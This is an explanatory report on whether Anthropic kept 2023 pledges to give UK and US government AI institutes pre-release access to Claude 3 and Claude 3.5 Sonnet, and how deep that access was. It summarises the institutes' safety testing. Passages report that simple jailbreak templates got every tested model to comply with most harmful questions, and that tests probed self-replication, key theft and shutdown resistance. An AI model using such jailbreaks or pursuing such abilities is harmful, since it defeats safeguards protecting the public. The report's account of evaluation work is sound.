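# Anthropic's record on giving the UK and US government AI institutes access to its models before release

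## The institutes, and what was promised in 2023

Anthropic is an American company that develops the Claude family of AI models. It competes with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a few others to build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Since late 2023, Britain and the United States have each had a government institute whose job includes testing such systems, if possible before the public can use them. Testing before release, usually called pre-deployment testing, lets an outside body examine a model while the developer can still fix it or hold it back.

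Anthropic takes part in pre-release testing voluntarily. In November 2023 the British government announced that Anthropic and other developers had agreed to let governments test new models before release. People have argued ever since about what the companies agreed to, or whether they agreed to anything. Any judgment of Anthropic's later conduct depends on the answer, so a few speeches and statements from 2023 need a close reading.

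### Two institutes without a legal hold on developers

The British body began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023 and funded with £100 million. It became the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, at the end of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Its first job, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, was to get ready to test, before their release, the powerful models expected in 2024. In February 2025 a new government renamed it the AI Security Institute, which kept the initials UK AISI. ITPro's *UK government signs up Anthropic to improve public services* reported both the new name and a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement with no legal force, under which the government and Anthropic would explore using Claude in public services. UK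 AISI puts its current funding at £66 million a year.

The American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), dates from the same week. Vice-President Kamala Harris spoke about it in London on 1 November 2023, and it was set up within NIST, the Department of Commerce's standards agency. It was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025.

Neither institute can demand a model from a developer, and neither can stop a release. British ministers wrote as much when they set theirs up. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) they described a body that "is not a regulator" and that holds no responsibility for release decisions. Its tests are not "government safety certificates" either, as UK AISI later put it. Ministers have kept to this line. To a question in October 2025 about making pre-deployment tests compulsory, the junior minister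 Kanishka Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered that UK AISI works "in voluntary collaboration" with developers and had tested over 30 models so far. A similar question in April 2026 drew the reply, from Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, that the vast majority of AI systems should face regulation at the point of use. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex drew the blunt conclusion in September 2026, in a post that The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quoted: an institute that relies on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth". (The American government does hold one hard lever, export control, and in 2026 it used it to make Anthropic suspend access to two models. CAISI itself has no such power.)

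The British government also keeps quiet about individual tests. In January 2026 it was asked in a parliamentary question whether UK AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. Narayan (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government does not give a running commentary. Outsiders learn of a test only when the institute or the developer publishes something, so the absence of an announcement is weak evidence that no test took place.

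### What testers do, and what they need for it

UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes the British methods. Automated question sets give a broad, shallow picture of what a model knows. Experts then spend time with the model and try to break its safeguards, the training and filters meant to stop it from helping with harmful requests. Other studies measure whether an attacker would do better with the model than with a web search, and whether the model can act as an agent, planning and using tools by itself. The institute's main worries were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, effects on society, and systems that operate with little supervision. Early results suggest why it was in a hurry. When its staff put 101 microbiology questions to language models from 2021 to 2023, accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%.

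UK AISI also acknowledged that it could not test every model. It would choose by estimated risk, based on factors such as the computing power used to train a model and how widely the developer planned to release it. Even a developer that cooperated fully would therefore release some models that UK AISI had not tested.

Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had organised the summit as Sunak's representative, gave MPs two reasons why governments should test models even though developers run their own tests. He was speaking on 8 November 2023, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). He said private companies do not know enough about the most extreme cyber and biological threats to test for them. He also said commercial pressure had changed, because OpenAI had no serious rival when it spent six months testing GPT-4, whereas each month of testing would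 now be a month in which the product earned nothing from consumers.

Access for such tests varies in timing, duration and depth. Testers might receive a model during training, a few weeks before launch, just before it, or afterwards, and only the earlier dates leave the developer time to act on what they find. A few days may be enough for automated question sets but hardly for a study with human volunteers. Depth means whatever testers receive beyond ordinary use of the model. Clifford's minimum was that governments should test a model in whatever form the public will get it: through a chat window if that is the product, with the option of further training if customers will have it, and in full if the developer plans to publish the model. He told MPs that Britain had not asked for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and that it had "logging-free access", under which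 companies would not use the institute's inputs in later models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes much deeper access: versions ranging from wholly unprotected to fully safeguarded, "helpful-only" variants without the training to refuse harmful requests, and internal documents on how the safeguards work and where they had failed. In a press release, "pre-deployment access" could mean three days with a chat window or a month with all of these.

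### "Early or priority access": June to October 2023

The first public pledge came on 12 June 2023, when Sunak (2023), in *PM London Tech Week speech*, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had "committed to give early or priority access" to their models, for use in research and safety work. He said the access would improve evaluations and give a clearer picture of what the systems could offer and what dangers they posed.

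Because the pledge was for "early or priority access", a company could have kept it by giving the taskforce priority access to a model already on sale, without showing anybody an unreleased one. Sunak did not mention release dates or say that the access would extend to each new model. He did name Anthropic as having "committed", which none of the later Bletchley Park texts did.

It was also unclear whether the June pledge, which the companies had made to the taskforce, extended to the institute. In the institute's founding paper five months later, the UK government recalled the pledge and added, "We will seek that these companies will also provide access for the Institute", suggesting that it did not yet have that commitment. Clifford told MPs that the three companies had agreed to give access to "what was the taskforce but is now the institute". But he also said that officials were still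 negotiating the access agreements with those three, and he called the agreements hugely complex because of the commercial, intellectual property and security interests at stake.

Anthropic made few statements of its own in this period. Before the summit, the government asked leading developers about their safety practices. Anthropic replied in a letter of 5 October, which it published in nine parts as *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries*. In the part on outside testing, *Red teaming and model evaluations*, the company listed the outsiders who had examined its models: the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that checks whether a model could gather resources, copy itself and resist shutdown; a benchmarking project at Stanford University; and an unnamed contractor that looked for misuse relevant to national security. It argued for more money for NIST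 and wrote that democratic governments "could—and should—play a larger role" in testing. It did not mention the June pledge or the taskforce, and it did not offer the British government any access.

That doesn't mean much, because the recipient of the letter already knew about the pledge, and nobody expects a company to negotiate in a document it means to publish. Still, Anthropic was answering the British government about testing, and it named an American agency as the one it wanted at the centre.

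Some access existed by then. A week before the summit, Sunak (2023) said in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that the companies had "already trusted the UK with privileged access to their models", which he called unique in the world. He also said that Britain would not rush to regulate and would instead build the capability inside government to evaluate models. That choice made the government dependent on the companies' goodwill.

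### Three texts from 2 November

On the summit's second day, Sunak chaired a session with like-minded governments and leading developers. Three British documents from that day describe the result differently.

Only one of the documents, the chair's statement published by the UK government as *Safety Testing* (2023), lists the companies as parties to the plan for testing, with Anthropic between Amazon Web Services and Google. No company undertakes in it to hand a model to a government. The leaders and companies "recognised the importance" of bringing governments and developers together to collaborate on testing the next generation of models. The statement's other verbs, such as "noted" and "acknowledged", are equally mild. Participants acknowledged that somebody should rigorously assess the risks of new models before and after deployment, and that developers have a responsibility to devise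 and conduct safety tests. They also "expressed the shared ambition" to put the outcomes of the session into practice together.

The statement is more precise about which government should oversee which models. Governments recognised their increasing role in ensuring external evaluations of models "developed within their countries", under their own legal frameworks and in collaboration with other governments "as appropriate". They planned to share the results, where safe, with other countries where the model would be used. Those countries remained free to protect their citizens as they saw fit. Because Anthropic develops Claude in the United States, this arrangement makes the US government responsible for ensuring that Claude is tested, while the UK can expect to receive the results and keeps its own responsibilities. The statement describes the British institute as the UK's contribution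 to the effort, with the goal of having its evaluations ready for the next generation of models.

Sunak (2023) went further in the later *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, telling the press that governments and companies had "reached a landmark agreement" and would work together on "testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". He complained that until then only the companies had tested their own models, and said that this must change. He described governments and companies as agreeing to do what, in the statement, they had only recognised as important. He also dropped the statement's division by home country, and welcomed the companies' agreement "to deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models". The statement makes no such claim about Britain. But he named no model or date, and agreeing to work together on testing falls well short of promising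 that every new model will reach the institute before launch.

The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) contains the strongest wording, but it describes what was agreed in three different ways. In the introduction, countries and companies "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release, partly through the safety institutes. Later, the companies agreed to "support" appropriate independent evaluation of the next iteration of their models, which could mean a test by a contractor. Finally, the UK "welcomed commitments from companies in attendance" to work with its institute "to allow for pre-deployment testing of their frontier AI models", and to work with other countries' institutes, including the American one. This last sentence is the closest published wording to the promise as most people remember it, because it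 names a recipient (UK AISI), specifies a time (before deployment) and uses the word "commitments".

But the British government wrote this about the companies and did not name them. The same summary refers readers to the chair's statement for the plan, and the plan contains no such commitments. Either the companies made them at the meeting or in private, or officials overstated what the companies had agreed to.

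The companies' statements that day do not help to decide between these. *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, the UK government's press release, quotes Sunak on a "historic agreement" to test models before and after release. It also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who welcomed the institute, praised independent evaluations and looked forward to "partnering closely". The UK government's announcement of the institute included similar quotations from executives at seven companies, among them OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. All seven welcomed the institute, but none mentioned giving it a model before release.

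Reporters noticed some of the ambiguity. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) said it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding. Inquirer's *At UK's AI Summit developers and govts agree on testing* described an agreement "on the principle" of rigorous assessment before and after deployment, which is a fair paraphrase of the statement. Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* followed the speech instead and named Anthropic among the companies that had agreed to "deepen access".

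### Did Anthropic commit to anything?

The difference did not matter until spring 2024, when the press reported that developers, including Anthropic, had released models without letting UK AISI test them first. People then began to accuse the companies of breaking their promises.

The defence is that no developer has published a text in which it undertakes to submit its models to the British institute before release, and the one joint statement seems worded almost to avoid the point. All stronger claims come from a government that had staked a good deal of prestige on the summit and had every reason to describe its outcome generously. There is also a practical argument that if outsiders punish companies for breaking commitments they never made, companies learn that it hardly matters what they commit to.

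British officials gave Parliament a different account in the weeks after the summit. Clifford, who had been close to the negotiations, told MPs on 8 November that the companies had agreed to work with governments on testing their next generation of models before release, and that "all nine of the companies signed up". (The statement has ten names because it lists Google and Google DeepMind separately.) A day later the government's written statement to the House, published in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), described a "joint agreement" to test frontier models before and after they roll out. On 28 November the AI minister, Viscount Camrose, went further, saying in the Communications and Digital Select Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) that the companies had, voluntarily and uniquely to Britain, "agreed to hand over their models for our safety evaluation".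 On 13 December the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, told MPs in another session of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) that the companies had "voluntarily signed up to that landmark agreement" to allow pre-deployment testing.

Clifford is probably the best witness among them, because he readily admitted the arrangement's weaknesses. Asked whether the companies could control access, he called it "a non-binding agreement between the parties" and said that in theory they could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow", though he believed they had entered into it in good faith. But he was wrong, or at least imprecise, when he told MPs that the statement from the second day showed the companies agreeing to provide access for pre-deployment tests. The statement contains no such agreement, and perhaps he was remembering the conversation rather than the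 text.

Ministers also used the agreement as a reason for not legislating. Donelan told the committee that a law takes about a year, that the next models would arrive within six months, and that the government had managed to act in time without one. A bishop on the Lords committee asked Camrose what sanction a company would face for declining the government's safety suggestions. Camrose replied that, unless the company had broken an existing rule, its refusal would be evidence of the need to regulate quickly. Companies that preferred voluntary arrangements to a statute therefore benefited from the belief that a commitment existed, whether or not they had encouraged it.

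The belief spread beyond ministers. *Safety first?*, from the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, says that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had "committed to provide the UK AISI with pre-release access" to their latest models. It dates the commitment to before the summit, and its list of companies matches neither Sunak's three from June nor Clifford's nine. In May 2024 the Commons science committee raised concerns about reports that UK AISI could not access some developers' models. According to Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, the committee called on the next government to identify any developer that had refused access, "in contravention of the agreement" at the summit. UK AISI was more careful than the politicians. In February 2024 it wrote only that the companies had "recognised the importance of collaborating on testing" and had agreed to work with governments on it, and in May it named Anthropic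 among those that had "agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations".

Anthropic's *Thoughts on the US Executive Order, G7 Code of Conduct* (2023), an account of the week's events published three days after the summit, covers the summit declaration signed by 28 countries, the planned scientific report, Amodei's own remarks and both new institutes. It mentions neither the agreement on testing nor the chair's statement, although Sunak had presented the agreement as one of the summit's main achievements. The company confirmed that the British institute's experts had "already been working to privately test out" models from developers including Anthropic. It called this the most technically sophisticated government engagement it had taken part in, and hoped for more like it. The account ends with a general assurance that the company was "committed to playing our part" in government efforts to evaluate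 and monitor AI.

Anthropic's silence can be read either way. If it had made a firm promise, it would surely have wanted the credit, since it liked to present itself as a leader on safety. If it had made none, the Prime Minister had just told the world that it had, and Anthropic did not correct him. Its silence would have been understandable at first, because officials were still negotiating over access and contradicting a head of government in public is a poor way to begin a partnership. Those reasons weakened as the months passed. A company does not have to correct every rumour about itself, but ministers repeated this one to Parliament and built policy on it. (Sunak has since become a senior adviser to Anthropic, and the UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* deals with the appointment.)

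Some spoken understanding about testing before release very likely existed. Several officials described it consistently, and one of them had helped to bring it about. It is much less likely that anyone had settled which models it covered, how early testers would get them, or for how long. Each side could therefore have left Bletchley Park with a different but sincere belief about what they had agreed.

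### Three ways to read the promise

On the least demanding reading, Anthropic is bound, morally if not legally, by the text of the chair's statement. That text records a recognition that developers and governments should collaborate on testing the next generation of models, before and after release, and a shared ambition to make that happen. Steady cooperation in good faith satisfies this. A breach would take something like a general withdrawal from testing, rather than a single launch without a government test. The June pledge of "early or priority access" is consistent with this reading, since the company could honour it with models that were already public.

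Most critics have in mind the spoken promise, made in Sunak's closing speech and recorded in the "commitments" of the chair's summary. Under that promise, government testers, including UK AISI, should get each new frontier model before the public does. Clifford's minimum is that they get it in the form customers will have, and early enough for the access to count as testing. The promise's scope is vague. Clifford spoke of "the next generation of their models", which he expected in 2024, so a strict reader could argue that the promise lapsed once that generation was out. Sunak's phrase "new AI models" has no such limit, and ministers never suggested one. It is also unclear whether a modest upgrade of an existing model counts. The fairest test is probably whether the developer presents the model as a marked advance, because the institute meant to concentrate on the most capable systems.

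Another reading, the duty to the home government, rests on the words "developed within their countries". Under it, Anthropic would owe pre-release access mainly to the American institute, and Britain would get only what Washington passed on or the company chose to add. The statement firmly supports this reading, and a company could defend it as the only workable rule if dozens of countries set up institutes. But British officials plainly did not understand the deal that way. Clifford described countries working with the companies "that operate in their jurisdictions", which includes Britain, and according to the chair's summary, the companies committed themselves to the British institute first and to others as well. In November 2023 the American institute was also little more than an announcement, and Anthropic signed an agreement with it only in August 2024, some months after developers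 made further commitments at the Seoul summit. Until then, a duty owed to Washington alone would have been owed to an office that could not yet test anything. Since then, Anthropic could meet the duty to its home government and still break the spoken promise, for example by releasing a model that the Americans had tested for weeks and the British had never seen.

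## Claude 3, March 2024: released without a reported UK test

Claude 3, released on 4 March 2024, was the first new generation of Anthropic's models after the Bletchley Park summit. It was therefore the company's first chance to keep its promise, though the exact terms of that promise are unclear. Six weeks later Politico reported that Anthropic had not yet let the British institute test its models before release. The evidence for this is decent, but weaker than the story's many repetitions suggest.

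### Developers ask how long a test takes

In early February, a month before the launch, the Financial Times reported that large AI companies wanted the institute to speed up its tests and explain them. According to Gale's (2024) summary of the story, *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'*, the companies had asked how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found faults. Unnamed sources close to the companies pointed out that no law required a company to change a product or delay its release because of a test.

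Anthropic may not have been one of the complainants. Gale's summary and Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests* both list Google, DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. Both lists begin with "including", so they don't rule Anthropic out.

The questions were fair. A company cannot easily schedule a test of unknown length before a launch, and the Bletchley Park texts did not settle whether a bad result should stop a release, delay it or only be something for the developer to consider.

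Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, replied on LinkedIn that "companies agreed that governments should test their models before they are released" and that his institute was now doing so. A government spokesperson told the Financial Times that testing was already under way and that pre-deployment access was one of the key agreements companies had signed up to at the summit. The spokesperson said of the companies that, where the institute found risks, "we would expect them to take any relevant action ahead of launching". British officials had thus publicly restated how they understood the deal weeks before Anthropic released Claude 3.

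UK AISI published its approach to evaluations on 9 February, the day after Gale's article. It answered some of the developers' questions, but its answers were unlikely to reassure them. It would give feedback without any warranty that the feedback was accurate, and it would keep the details of its methods confidential to stop anyone from manipulating the results. It did not say how long a test would take. There were good reasons for these conditions (a secret set of questions loses its value once a developer can train a model on it), but together they made the offer awkward, because a company would be holding back a product for a test it could not inspect, from a tester that did not vouch for the results.

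The institute could run such tests by then. Digital Watch reported that it was examining unreleased models as well as existing ones, and gave Google's Gemini Ultra as the example. The institute had also allocated £1 million for work on jailbreaking (using prompts to get a chatbot to bypass its safeguards) and spear-phishing (using tailored messages to steal information).

### The launch and the model card

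Anthropic announced three Claude 3 models: Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, the most capable. It said that they could outperform OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra and that Opus had "near-human levels of comprehension and fluency on complex tasks", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic debuts Claude 3 model series with 'near-human' capabilities in some areas* (2024). Voicebot's *Anthropic Releases Claude 3 Generative AI Models Claiming to Beat GPT-4* (2024) reported that Opus and Sonnet were available immediately in 159 countries, with Haiku to follow. Opus was more than a minor upgrade, so if the promise covered any new frontier models, it covered Opus.

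The model card, Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, describes a good deal of safety testing, and Anthropic appears to have organised all of it. The company had adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of in-house rules about which dangers to test for and what precautions to take. Under this policy it tested a version of Opus that refused fewer requests, looking for three kinds of dangerous ability:

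- **Biological weapons.** Anthropic compared people who used the model with people who had only an internet search. Those with an unprotected model answered harmful questions slightly more accurately and in less time. Those with the safeguarded model did no better than the searchers.
- **Cyberattacks.** Opus made no meaningful progress on expert-level problems unless the testers gave it hints. It scored 30% on one task, but outside advisers read the transcripts and were not worried.
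- **Acting and spreading on its own.** The model failed at least three of five tasks, which included stealing the access keys of other users and writing a program that copies itself to undefended machines.

Anthropic concluded that the model showed no sign of catastrophic risk and released it with its ordinary precautions.

The card names no British or American government tester. It mentions "expert consultants" and "expert advisors" without identifying them. It refers to the British government only as the publisher of safety guidance from the time of the summit, and Anthropic wrote that its policy substantially overlapped with that guidance. The company also wrote that it regularly engaged with government to share findings, which is different from giving government access to a model.

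An official could still have seen Claude 3 before its release. The institute kept most of its work confidential and could have asked Anthropic to keep a test confidential too, and an unnamed consultant might conceivably have worked for a government. But Anthropic cited the official guidance it followed, and a government test would have impressed readers far more, so the failure to mention one is mild evidence that none took place.

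Testing by a second team might well have been useful. Anthropic admitted that some of its biology results suggested its tests had not brought out everything Opus could do, and that it could improve its methods with more time. Clifford also thought private companies knew too little about biology and hacking. Government specialists would perhaps have reached the same verdict with stronger evidence.

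Three weeks after the launch, Anthropic published *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024). It argued that its own kind of testing was "insufficient" because it relied on decisions by single private companies. It expected some form of outside testing to become a legal requirement for widely used models, and it wanted governments to test for national security risks, where the relevant knowledge is partly classified. The government bodies named in the essay were American. Anthropic also named a contractor, Gryphon Scientific, that had built tests for it, but it listed trying out assessment by "government partners" as something it would do in the future.

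If UK AISI had tested Claude 3 a few weeks earlier, the essay would have been the natural place to mention it. But the essay's use of the future tense is only limited evidence that no test had happened, because the same list included work Anthropic had already begun, such as implementing its scaling policy.

### What Politico reported, and who contradicted it

Politico's article appeared on 19 April 2024, and the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, summarised it in a newsletter. According to passages quoted in an online forum thread, Anthropic had yet to allow the institute to test its models before release. Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, told Politico that Anthropic was working with the institute on how governments might test models before deployment. He also said, "Pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but very difficult to implement."

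The second remark was quoted much more widely than the first. The Center for AI Safety quoted it but left out Clark's statement about working with the institute. Its newsletter presented the episode as a strong signal that AI companies should not be trusted to keep safety commitments that conflict with their business interests. After readers objected that they could find no published commitment, the Center revised the newsletter's opening paragraph to describe the evidence more clearly. Together, Clark's two remarks suggest that Anthropic accepted the principle but still had no working arrangement more than five months after the summit.

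According to the newsletter, people at other developers worried that testing might leak trade secrets and slow down releases. Those worries, together with the unanswered questions from February, make Clark's complaint about the difficulty of testing look reasonable. But by then the institute had tested at least one unreleased model, reportedly from Google DeepMind, so a developer that wanted to solve these problems could do it.

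In the quoted passage, Politico cites four people close to the matter for its statement that OpenAI and Meta had granted no access to their coming models. It gives no source except Clark for the next sentence, which is about Anthropic. The same four people may have supplied that claim too, but the thread doesn't make this clear. Clark's response is probably better evidence, because in the quoted remarks he explained the gap when he could have denied it. If Anthropic had given the institute Claude 3 in February, he could easily have said so, unless a confidentiality agreement prevented it.

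A commentator in the forum thread gave a second-hand account that contradicted the story. People at the institute and at one developer had privately said that the article was "very wrong" and that Google DeepMind was not the only company sharing models before release, according to the commentator. They had also said it was hard to say more because information about unreleased models is secret. The commentator identified the developer only as "OpenAI or Anthropic".

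This deserves some weight. People on both sides of the arrangement apparently agreed, and secrecy could plausibly explain their silence, since the British government consistently refuses to discuss individual tests. But the claim is anonymous hearsay, and even if it is entirely true, it may not concern Claude 3, because the developer might have been OpenAI. The reason given for secrecy also fits a model still awaiting release much better than it fits Claude 3, which had been on sale for more than six weeks when the article appeared. Both accounts can be largely right if some developer other than Google DeepMind had begun to share an unreleased model by the spring, and Anthropic had released Claude 3 before making any such arrangement.

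Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, did not tell the Commons on 17 April which models the institute was testing before release, and the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee still had no answer when it finished its report in May. *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) qualified its concern about the press reports with "if true". It asked the government to list the models the institute had tested before release, summarise the findings, and say whether developers had made changes as a result or had declined to. It also asked which models the institute had failed to get access to, and why. A full reply would have shown whether the institute tested Claude 3 before release. According to the law firm Wiggin, a later government responded that work was continuing on securing access agreements with developers for testing before and after release.

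### The institute's results in May

The AI Safety Institute published its own account, *Our fourth progress report* (2024), on 20 May 2024, just before the international summit in Seoul. In it, Hogarth wrote that the institute had tested "a frontier model before it was deployed", as the Chancellor had already announced in the Budget. He did not name the model. The Budget fell on 6 March, two days after the Claude 3 launch, so the dates alone do not rule out Claude 3, but Politico's reporting suggests it was Google's Gemini. Hogarth also wrote of "real engagement" from the leading companies on pre-deployment testing and promised to share more later. His account would fit a situation in which several developers were negotiating or starting to share models but only one had completed a test.

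On the same day, the AI Safety Institute published its first detailed results in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, which covers five language models already in public use and calls them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. The institute had asked the models more than 600 privately written questions on chemistry and biology, and most of the models did about as well as human experts with PhDs or relevant work experience. In hacking exercises, the best models solved more than half of the problems meant for high-school students but struggled with those meant for university students. Working as agents, two models completed 20–40% of software tasks that would take an expert less than an hour, but none of the models completed a long task.

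The worst results concerned safeguards. The institute attacked four of the models with fairly simple techniques, such as placing a harmful question inside a prepared template. Within five attempts per question, every model complied at least once with almost every harmful question. The attacks did not noticeably reduce the quality of answers to harmless questions on similar subjects.

Claude 3 may have been among the five models the institute tested in April. It was already public by then, but Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported that the institute declined to say whose models it had used. The institute gave each developer the detailed findings for its own model. If Anthropic received such findings for Claude 3, they came at least a month after its release.

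The attacks on safeguards used only standard queries that any paying customer can send, without model weights or a special version of the model. If the institute had its tests ready, Anthropic could have allowed the same examination in February by giving a few officials early access to Claude 3. The test would not have been deep and would have left Anthropic little time to fix anything, but it would have met Clifford's minimum of testing the model in the form the public was about to get. The possibility of such a test also makes "very difficult to implement" harder to accept as a full explanation.

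### Refusal or delay

Anthropic most likely released Claude 3 without any UK government test. Nothing published shows a US test either, and the US institute had no access agreement with the company until August. The promise as spoken was that governments would see each new frontier model before the public did, and Anthropic failed to keep it the first time it applied. Clark's talks with the institute were probably enough to meet the mildest version, which required only good-faith collaboration.

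It is unclear whether the government institute asked for access to Claude 3 in time. The Ada Lovelace Institute wrote in May that three of the four major developers had failed to provide "the requested pre-release access", but it relied on press reports and gave no details of a request to Anthropic. If the government institute asked and Anthropic refused, the refusal plainly breached what ministers said they had been promised. If the two were still negotiating terms, Anthropic chose to launch rather than wait for the test, but the government institute was partly to blame because in February it had still not told developers how long a test would take.

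## Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024, and the agreement with the US institute

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024, two months after Jack Clark told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "very difficult to implement". In its launch post, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024), the company wrote that it had "recently provided" the model to UK AISI for a safety evaluation before deployment, and that the institute had completed its tests and shared the results with its US counterpart. The *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, published with the launch, adds that UK AISI tested a "near-final model".

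UK AISI confirmed the test to the news service MLex. Hersey (2024) reported in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute* that the institute had received only one other model before its release, from Google DeepMind. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) later cited three people with knowledge of the matter in support of earlier reports that UK AISI had tested Google's Gemini Ultra before launch. If Hersey was right, UK AISI did not test Claude 3 before its release, which until then had only been the most likely reading of the evidence. Anthropic also seems to have been slow in the spring rather than unwilling, since the obstacles Clark complained of took about two months to overcome.

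The new model was important enough to fall under the spoken promise of 2023. Anthropic presented it as a "leap in intelligence" that beat Claude 3 Opus on most measures at the price of a mid-range model. On the company's own test of fixing and extending software, it solved 64% of the problems, against 38% for Opus. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the full set of danger tests, because the model fell short of a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of the scale of training. Anthropic ran a lighter set anyway, and the model also got a government test. No government test was reported for Opus, even though it had gone through the company's full protocol.

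For this release, Anthropic probably kept the spoken promise, at least in its basic form, because UK AISI had the model before the public did. Neither side has disclosed how long before. "Near-final" suggests that the testers saw roughly what customers would get and that Anthropic could still have changed something, but it could describe a model three days or a month from launch.

### What became public

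Anthropic did not publish any of UK AISI's findings, list the subjects the institute had tested, or mention any change made in response. It did describe a change prompted by another outside group, saying it had used feedback from child safety experts at Thorn to update its classifiers, the programs that screen for harmful content. UK AISI may have found nothing that needed fixing, or Anthropic may have agreed to keep the details private.

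UK AISI told MLex that it would publish part of the results at some point, but no separate account of the June test seems to have followed. The closest thing to one was a joint report in November, in which US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and used the June model as a baseline. Given ten attempts at each hacking task, the June model solved 82% of the 29 tasks that UK AISI rated as suitable for a technical person without security training, and 29% of the 14 tasks meant for someone with one to three years' experience in security. The institutes identified this baseline as the public release, so the figures do not show how the version that UK AISI received before launch performed.

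In *Our First Year*, UK AISI's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, wrote that the institute could not release all its results because they often contain sensitive material. According to TIME, it also often did not disclose whether companies had acted on its findings, citing security and intellectual property. Those are good reasons to withhold the information a model can provide about pathogens. It's harder to see how either side would have revealed a secret by publishing how many weeks the test took or whether the testers had a version without safeguards.

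### Was the access shallow?

On launch day, Stein-Perlman (2024) criticized the access in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post with the same title as Anthropic's own. He wrote that UK AISI had seemingly got "only maximally shallow access", reasoning that Anthropic would have mentioned deeper access if it had given any. The addendum also refers to "internal research techniques" for getting answers the model would otherwise refuse to give, which suggested to him that Anthropic had not shared them. He noted that Google DeepMind had let external testers turn its safety filters down or off. He thought shallow access was better than none, but warned that a tester could miss a dangerous ability that users would later find with much more time and better methods.

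UK AISI raised similar concerns about shallow testing in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which it wrote after several pre-deployment tests and which does not single out any developer. Testers need a helpful-only version of the model as well as the version customers will get. They also need to be able to switch safeguards on and off, and to train the model further. A refusal is evidence about the safeguards, but it hides what the model can do without them. If a model declines to explain a step in growing a virus, the tester still doesn't know whether it could have explained the step correctly. Someone who later finds a way past the refusal could then use an ability that nobody has measured.

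Apart from refusals, a model's performance in tests depends on how the tester words the request, on extra training in a narrow subject, and on the software around the model, which may let it search the internet or check its own work over many steps. UK AISI admitted that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to find the most a determined user might achieve with a model. It therefore wanted regular technical discussions with the developer's evaluators, who know which methods get the best performance from a model, and access to their internal results to calibrate its own.

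Here UK AISI put figures on how long testing would take, which developers had asked about in February. Automated tests would take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checking and writing up the results. If those tests turned up something worrying, further work by hand would take one or two weeks. A full examination by experts, perhaps with human volunteers, would take several weeks more. The institute described these stages as an ideal it was working towards. It tried to save time by designing its tests and drafting its report outline before a model arrived, and it was considering doing most of the work on an earlier, similar model. Even so, fully investigating a worrying result could easily take a month or longer, so a developer that hands over its model a week before launch in effect leaves time only for the automated tests.

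Stein-Perlman's argument from silence is fairly weak. The addendum's whole safety section fits on one page. Anthropic gave no scores there for its own tests of dangerous abilities and wrote only one sentence about METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems can act autonomously. Anthropic wrote so little about its own work that it might well have left out the terms of somebody else's. The word "internal" doesn't settle much either, because the passage describes how Anthropic ran its tests, not whether it shared the techniques.

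But the same passage contains better evidence for his conclusion. Anthropic explains that it used the techniques to approximate the results a helpful-only version would have given. That suggests the company had no such version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet available for its own tests, and so had none to share with UK AISI. UK AISI most likely tested the ordinary model, which refuses some requests.

TIME reported that after Sunak's announcement in June 2023, the government first asked the companies for model weights, which they considered out of the question. It dropped the request once it became clear that a chat interface was enough for the tests it planned. (Matt Clifford had told MPs that Britain had not asked for weights, so either he or TIME's sources were mistaken, or he meant a later stage of the talks.) According to TIME, testers then worked on models that stayed on the companies' computers.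 The companies agreed to keep no logs, as Clifford had also said, and not to require individual testers to identify themselves. In return, testers would not type in classified information. They asked about harmless viruses instead of dangerous ones, reasoning that a model able to plan advanced experiments with one could do so with the other. TIME wrote that UK AISI ran tests of this kind on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told the magazine that some experiments could be done only inside the companies "at least with the current level of access".

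The evidence still doesn't support "maximally shallow". The promise not to keep logs was a real concession, and outsiders don't know whether Anthropic's staff briefed the testers or how long the testers had.

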